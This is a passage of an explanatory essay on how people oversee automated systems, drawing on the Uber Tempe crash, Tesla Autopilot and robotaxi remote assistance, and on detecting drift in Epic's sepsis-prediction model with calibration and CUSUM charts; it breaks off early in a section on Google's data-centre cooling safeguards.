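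Uber deliberately suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software held off braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. If it still could not avoid the crash within those limits when the second ended, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

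In Tempe, that second mattered less than the four before it. By a rough calculation, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car from 39 mph to a little over 30 mph, or to around 22 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed. In Uber's own simulation of its September 2018 software, which keeps an object's history when its classification changes, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

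### How one person became the last protection

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

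Until the fall of 2017, Uber also put a second employee in the passenger seat to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet made the recording simpler and using single operators allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television for 39 minutes, although the second employee's main job had not been to watch the road, and a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment.

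The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. During the final trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the collision happened 23 minutes later. This behavior fits the laboratory finding that people check automation less when it is steadily reliable, although choosing to stream a show goes well beyond a gradual loss of vigilance.

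Uber could have discovered this, because a camera was filming her. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. It blamed her distraction for her failure to see Herzberg in time and faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such distraction.

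### What the operator could not see

While the car was moving, the tablet showed the car's route and progress but not the software's classifications or predicted paths, so an operator watching it would not have known that these were wrong. An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg through the windshield, under working streetlights, but would have had to guess whether the car would avoid her. Waiting to see whether it slowed down would have used up the time available for braking.

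A display of the classifications would have helped only someone who was looking at it and would have drawn attention away from the road. A sound would have been better. Nineteen minutes before the collision, an audible alert signaled that the automation was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take back control. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Times also varied widely in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), where Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator. With no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control.

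From 44 mph, the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds at a steady speed. Full braking therefore had to begin at least 1.1 seconds before impact. With a three-second response, only the earliest alerts would have been useful:

| Possible trigger for an alert | Seconds before impact | Seconds left after a three-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detects an unknown object in the road | 5.2 | 2.2 |
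| The object's classification has changed twice | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Volvo's collision warning, if it had been on | 2.5 | None |
| The software recognizes an emergency | 1.2 | None |
| The actual alert | 0.2 | None |

An alert for every unknown object would sound constantly in a city, but one limited to objects in the road ahead whose classification keeps changing might be tolerable. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times with its cameras recording, so engineers could probably have tested such a rule on the recorded trips and counted the false alarms.

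The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The estimate is cautious because it reserves the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed. An operator already watching the road also does not need extra time to look up and work out what is happening. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop even if she had braked instantly.

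Uber resumed testing nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two employees again, and Volvo's braking system stayed on. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Drivers who supervise partial automation

Far more people supervise automation in their own cars than work as safety drivers. Partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. These drivers have no supervisor and no three-week training course. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving partial automation, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

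In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on a study that filmed 20 people, who each drove a borrowed car for a month, to see how their attention changed. The ten who drove a Volvo with lane centering were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but because the study compared the same people over time, the change is harder to attribute to the kind of person who buys such a car.

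*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examines 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's partial automation on highways. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterward, and they did not make up for looking elsewhere with longer looks ahead. Looking away from the road is less dangerous if the automation is handling the situation well, so these glances alone do not show that the drivers were less safe.

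The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. It linked 467 crashes to the system or its misuse. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA had enough data in 109 of these cases to judge when the hazard became visible. The driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds before in 19. Most of the 109 drivers had more time than an attentive operator would have had in the Tempe crash. The investigation did not establish how often drivers using Autopilot successfully stepped in, so these figures cannot show whether Autopilot raised or lowered the overall crash rate.

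NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks. Crashes continued, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

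Autopilot had long monitored attention mainly through the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the face measures attention more directly. In a 2022 test by the American Automobile Association, drivers looked down with their hands off the wheel, and cars with camera monitoring warned them about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than cars that monitored only the wheel, a difference of nine-tenths of a mile at 65 mph.

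A camera that monitors the driver is not enough if the software responds weakly to inattention. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored the driver and how they escalated their warnings, and found 11 poor and only one acceptable. Even a good camera measures only where the eyes point, so it can catch a driver who is watching a phone but can't reliably catch one who looks at the road without taking in what is there.

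### Who may command a robotaxi

Most robotaxi companies have removed the person from the driver's seat or plan to, but some still put an employee in the car for part of their operations. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat, and in 2026 Motional typically still had a human supervisor in the car. All of these companies also employ people who help the cars remotely.

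In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these remote staff. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that they can provide only information or advice. The other companies' letters describe similar arrangements, with Tesla as the main exception. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the replies and adds figures on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the staff:

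| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a tool can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the car proposes | 100–140, 500 at worst |
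| Motional | Approve plans or suggest paths | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents and either keeps driving or waits. An agent typically answers within seconds, and the software decides whether to use the answer. The car resolves most questions itself before the agent responds. According to Waymo's letter, the company had never used its tool for moving a car remotely at 2 mph outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only when a car is stopped and all other options have failed, so that the car doesn't have to wait for someone to come and drive it.

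Waymo agents do not approve every action, as a person "in the loop" usually would, or watch the car between questions, as a person "on the loop" usually would. This spares them hours of monitoring a reliable system. It also means that they become involved only when the software has detected that it might need help.

### Staffing and lost connections

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents were in the Philippines, and a specialized team in the US handled the most serious incidents. The fleet has since grown to 4,488, the number of cars covered by two November recalls (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The other companies have not published comparable figures, and all seven refused to tell Markey how often their cars need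 help.

That rate determines whether 70 agents are enough. The average number of agents busy at once is

N × r × s

where N is the number of cars on the road, r is how often each one asks for help, and s is how long an agent spends on each request. If 3,000 cars each asked once an hour and an answer took 30 seconds, 25 agents would be busy. If something made every car ask four times an hour, the work would require 100 agents. With 70 on duty, the queue would keep growing until the requests slowed down.

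In December 2025, a power failure put out the traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion. A company that has enough agents for a normal day can have too few when many cars need help at the same time.

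Companies have plans for losing a remote center or the connection to their cars. Waymo has four centers and moves work between them if one fails. Zoox also has several, and it can reduce the number of robotaxis in service when its staff are overloaded. If the connection fails, Waymo, Motional and Nuro cars are supposed to reach a safe position and stop. Zoox says its cars can also pull over without a connection.

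### The case for stopping without rescue

The companies argue that a car should not need a remote person to stay safe. Aurora requires that a truck be able to make a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway, if its request goes unanswered for any reason. Zoox's lawyer, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote that the company's staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. The software brakes and steers, and it can reject dangerous advice.

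The Tempe collision supports this design. If an operator in the car could not be relied on to respond within a second, neither can someone hundreds of miles away. A car at 65 mph travels 24 feet in 250 milliseconds, and nearly 500 feet if an agent takes five seconds to answer. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars usually avoid collisions by themselves, but it does not show what they do when remote staff give wrong answers.

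Markey's office replies that the argument assumes a car can always reach a safe place unaided. When a car signals for help because it cannot find a way forward, the same obstacle may keep it from pulling over. Stopping can also be dangerous in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine, though on a quiet street it is mostly a nuisance.

The office also doubts that the software will reject bad advice, because of a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no collision.

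Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or had received outdated images over a slow connection. The agent's location makes a missing license less likely, because Waymo's agents without US licenses work abroad. The agent may simply have misjudged the scene, but the NTSB had not determined the cause. The automation had acted correctly until a person intervened, as at Three Mile Island.

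The case also shows that a car can check only some of the advice it receives. If an agent suggests a path through a parked truck, the car can reject it because its own sensors detect the truck. But when the car requests help with whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer, because its sensors could not determine the answer themselves. The car in this case could have waited for a second agent to agree, or treated any stopped school bus as active until the stop arms folded in. Both would cause delays, but these are minor compared with the harm they might prevent.

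Remote staff are more useful when the car has stopped and they have time to think. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car braked without help. An agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

### When the car does not ask

When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the error itself does not trigger a request for remote advice. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department now barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company could show it had fixed the problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its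 self-driving cars after California ban*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

For errors like these, someone has to notice a pattern across many cars and decide whether to keep them on the road. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses and asked the company to stay off the roads during school bus hours. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend operations, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

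Waymo had updated its software before the district asked it to stand down, and said it had finished by November 17, 2025. But International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents now under federal review happened after that date. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 cars to find out whether the update had worked.

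## A sepsis prediction model whose accuracy changed

The Austin school district could show that Waymo's cars had a problem with school buses because it had counted 19 cases. Hospitals that use software to predict illness also have to count errors, because one wrong prediction proves very little. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a program that predicted sepsis, after its nurses reported getting too many. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment can save lives.

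### From a score to an alert

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. It built the Epic Sepsis Model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model takes facts already in the record, such as age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. It gives each one a weight and turns the sum into a risk:

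p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, each b is its weight, and the intercept, b₀, sets the general level of risk. The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert only if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

No instrument measures whether a patient will develop sepsis tonight, so a hospital has to check a model by comparing many of its predictions with what happened later. A ship's officer, by contrast, can check a displayed position against a light on shore within seconds.

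### What the Michigan validation found

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning would no longer be useful.

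The Michigan researchers first measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who will fall ill above those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

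At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients every time a score was high, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

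A warning helps most when doctors would otherwise treat a patient late. Of the patients the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics within three hours of developing sepsis. About 684 of the patients it missed, or 40%, also had not. The model therefore caught about 21% of the patients who got late treatment, compared with 39% of those who got timely treatment.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. Both points have some merit, but a higher threshold would have caught even fewer than 33% of cases, and the AUC does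 not depend on the threshold. The model also flagged 38 hospitalizations for each of those 183 patients.

Much of the gap comes from Epic and the Michigan researchers defining sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A model trained this way may learn to recognize that a doctor is already worried. HealthITAnalytics reports that in a later Michigan study, the model's accuracy fell to about 53%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

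A stricter definition and a different hospital could account for the whole drop from Epic's figures, so these results do not show that the model got worse between 2015 and 2019.

### The alerts of spring 2020

There is better evidence of a change over time from the first weeks of the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, with the threshold at 6 and at most one alert per patient per day:

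| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients is only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients than usual, or from patients whose risk the model overestimated.

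Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts. Their explanation is plausible because a virus was now giving many patients a fever, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure how many of the extra alerts were false.

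The committee did not need to settle that question before turning off the alerts. The hospital was short of staff time, and many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections. Clinicians could fall back on their own judgment, which they had never stopped using. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and kept them running until a revised model replaced them in November 2024.

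### Three causes of drift

Statisticians describe the data a model works with by a joint probability, which has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here x stands for the facts in a patient's record and y for whether the patient falls ill. P(x) describes which patients the hospital has, and P(y | x) describes how likely patients with given facts are to fall ill. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations* (2025) defines a dataset shift as any difference in the joint probability of x and y between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on.

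Sending the elective-surgery patients home changed P(x), the mix of patients the model saw. The model can still be right about each remaining patient, in which case a rise in alerts calls for more staff or a different threshold, and retraining would not help. A model is more likely to lose accuracy when it moves to a new setting. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis that had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one.

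When a hospital changes how it records data, the same patient produces a different x. The supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched to data software that stored the same measurements slightly differently. Another study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test was more useful for prediction than the result. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone on admission, every patient's score may rise. Recording can also change y. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes, diagnoses of severe sepsis almost immediately became 2.8 times as common, and the reported death rate fell.

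When the link between signs and disease, P(y | x), changes, the model is wrong even about patients whose records are accurate. This happened with fever in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also happened after statins, which protect against heart disease, came into wide use, and models built earlier began to misjudge patients' risk.

All three causes can produce the same rise in alerts, so a hospital cannot identify the cause by counting alerts. It can look for a recording problem by comparing stored values with readings from the bedside equipment. It can look for a changed link by comparing how many patients with the same score fell ill before and after the rise.

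### A 10% prediction on a ward where 20% fall ill

That second comparison tests calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the disease.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients on a new ward a risk of 10%, and 20 of them fall ill. The odds of illness should have been 1 to 9 and were really 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. If the ward raises everyone's odds by that factor, engineers can correct the model by adding the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81, to the intercept b₀:

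| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 60% |

The correction raises every prediction but leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would not notice the error. Its nurses might notice it, because with the alert threshold at 15%, none of those 100 patients would set off an alert even though their real risk was 20%.

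Two British models for predicting heart disease show how much calibration can matter. In a test on 2 million patients, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. It classified 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as above the 20% risk threshold for treatment, while the well-calibrated model classified 110 that way.

If fever has stopped being a good sign of sepsis, changing the intercept will not help. The model ranks some patients too high and others too low, so its discrimination also gets worse. Engineers have to re-estimate the weights or switch the model off.

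### Why outcomes are a poor yardstick

Every test so far relies on knowing who had sepsis, and that information arrives late. At the four health systems in a 2026 study, patients with sepsis stayed in the hospital for a median of 6 to 11 days. Researchers then need time to assemble and check the records. The Michigan study covered hospitalizations up to October 2019 and was published in June 2021, more than a year after the hospital had paused the alerts.

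The definition of sepsis also depends on what clinicians do. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of failing organs and a suspected infection. In the 2026 study, an infection counted as suspected if a clinician had ordered a culture of the patient's body fluids and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore contribute to a sepsis label, which makes the alert count as correct. If nobody treats a septic patient, the patient is labelled as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them isn't counted as an error.

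Successful treatment distorts the figures in the other direction. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that the more illness a model helps to prevent, the less accurate it appears. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those would develop sepsis without the warning. Early treatment prevents half of these cases, so only 15 occur. The other 15 look like false alarms, and the positive predictive value appears to be 15% when it is really 30%. Ansari and colleagues correct for this with

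true value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

P(D | A) is the observed share of flagged patients who fall ill, P(A) is the share of all patients the model flags, and CE is the change in the overall illness rate that the model causes. Here the model prevents 15 cases per 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.015, and the formula gives 0.15 + 0.015/0.10 = 0.30.

CE is hard to determine because nobody can observe the 15 cases that did not happen. Researchers have to estimate the effect of treatment while accounting for every reason that doctors treat some patients and not others, and they cannot test whether they have missed one. The cleanest alternative is to hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and count how many fall ill, but this could put those patients at risk once staff depend on the model.

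Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose tracking only patients who did not get the extra treatment, and comparing those with equal predicted risks. This is valid if, among patients with equal predicted risks, the choice to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill, or if any bias in that choice stays constant. But if doctors trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and a fault in the model takes longer to find.

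### Adding up small errors

Feng and colleagues detect the change with a version of the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to find small, lasting faults. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, from a maker of statistics software, describes the basic one-sided form:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The sum S starts at zero. Each week's z is the difference between the observed and expected results, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary noise from building up, and the chart signals when S exceeds a limit h.

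Suppose 100 patients a week get a predicted risk of 10%. The expected number of cases is 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. With k at 0.5 and h at 4:

| Week | Cases | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.00 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.33: signal |

The chart has signaled by week 7, even though no single week has the 16 cases it would take to be two standard deviations too high. On the ward where 20 patients in 100 fall ill, S would reach 5.67 in the second week.

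If the counts follow a normal distribution, these settings produce a false signal about once every 336 weeks and detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight weeks on average. A limit on single weekly counts with the same rate of false signals would take about 25 weeks on average to detect the same rise.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested such charts on newborn babies with low scores for condition at birth. One chart added up the differences between observed and expected cases. Another compared how likely each result was under the usual odds and under odds 50% higher. On the second chart, an illness in a patient with a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.36, while one in a patient at 50% adds only 0.18 because it is less surprising. The chart can therefore follow a mixed group of patients without signaling a fault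 in the model whenever there is a run of very sick ones.

A CUSUM can also track a model's outputs without waiting for outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) uses one to detect a rise or fall in how often AI programs that read chest X-rays each report a finding. It adjusts only for age and sex, so a real increase in pneumonia could trigger an alarm. Such a chart would have signaled in March 2020, but someone would still have had to find the cause.

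Some hospitals and vendors prefer to update the model continually rather than wait for an alarm. Feng and colleagues tried both approaches on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The unchanged version set off the alarm during the pandemic, while the continually retrained one stayed well calibrated. The researchers warn that the patients used for retraining must not also be used for monitoring, because the check would no longer be independent, much as a drifting gauge can skew the estimate of a tank's depth.

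### The nurse and the monitoring team

A nurse sees too few alerts to judge quickly whether a model's accuracy has fallen. If the positive predictive value dropped from 12% to 6%, the nurse would need to know the outcomes of about 190 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At one alert per shift, seeing that many would take more than a year. The 24 hospitals in the pandemic study together produced that many alerts in about five hours.

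Yet the nurses at Michigan raised the problem first. Nurses can notice that alerts have doubled without knowing any outcomes, and they can see what is different about the patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues want clinicians to report when predictions disagree with their judgment, and when something in their practice has changed, such as a form, a test or the kind of patient they see. Reporting disagreements works less well if the prediction has already shaped the nurse's judgment, as it did for the nursing students at Ohio State. Finlayson and colleagues also want hospitals to tell whoever reports a concern what came of it, which gives staff a reason to report the next one.

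A central team can find errors too small or too slow for anyone at the bedside to notice, such as a risk of 10% that has become 13%. But it needs enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a calibration curve. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day in 2019, so it would reach 200 in 25 days. A hospital with one case every two days would need more than a year, so small hospitals would have to pool their data. When Pew Charitable Trusts examined the original Epic model in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, no formal system existed to monitor it across sites.

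### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of weighted sums, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

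| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model was better at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or double its alerts.

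The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give reliable scores. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total there. Staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

The study cannot show how the revised model will perform over time, because Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data right after each hospital adopted it, when it had just been tuned.

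*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original model had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined studies of that model covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between sites (99.7%) reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the model's accuracy at any one hospital.

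Better prediction matters only if patients benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. This is encouraging, but hospitals that install alerts often improve other parts of their sepsis care at the same time, which may explain some of the difference. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which one system, TREWS, reduced deaths and organ failure. Clinicians' willingness to respond to TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so a model's effect can also change while its software stays the same.

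### Rules for monitoring after deployment

US hospitals have little binding guidance on any of this. Epic's original model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA stresses monitoring but does not specify how to detect drift, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026). In its guidance on planned changes, the FDA lets manufacturers set out in advance how they will modify a model and asks them to document the changes they make.

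Many developers and hospitals do not monitor their models. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in health care came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that hardly anyone pays for or requires re-evaluation.

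One proposed format for documenting clinical AI, *SMART* (2026), includes a sample monitoring plan. The hospital reviews calibration and discrimination every quarter, and retests the model if the disease's prevalence changes by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. The AUC limit would have triggered a retest of the original Epic model at Michigan, which had an AUC of 0.63. A quarterly review would have been too slow in the spring of 2020, when the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in about a month. A weekly count of alerts would have shown the rise in time. It costs almost nothing and requires no outcome data or agreed definition of sepsis.

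## Checks and overrides built into cooling control and ground-collision avoidance

Michigan's sepsis alerts continued until a committee paused them. Engineers can also build the override into the system, so that software checks each action before it takes effect and a simpler controller takes over when a check fails. Google did this for the equipment that cools its data centers, where software picks new settings every five minutes. The US Air Force did it for fighter jets about to hit the ground, when the pilot may have less than two seconds left to react.

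### Cooling Google's data centers

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers must remove. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for this equipment, and Google (2016) reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, write that the operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers, under the operators' supervision.

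Savings under direct control were 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, compared with the period before the AI took over. Some of that improvement may have come from changes in weather, equipment or the computers' workload between the two periods. Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the software within a narrower range of settings than it might have used.

### One action through every check

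Google's account describes the checks without the arithmetic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the rules for a later system with a similar algorithm, which DeepMind and Google tested in two commercial buildings. Suppose such a program considers raising a chiller's target temperature from 44°F to 45°F to save power, and the operators want the water supplied to the building to stay at or below 46°F. (The temperatures and power figures here are made up.)

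1. The program takes a snapshot of the plant's sensors.
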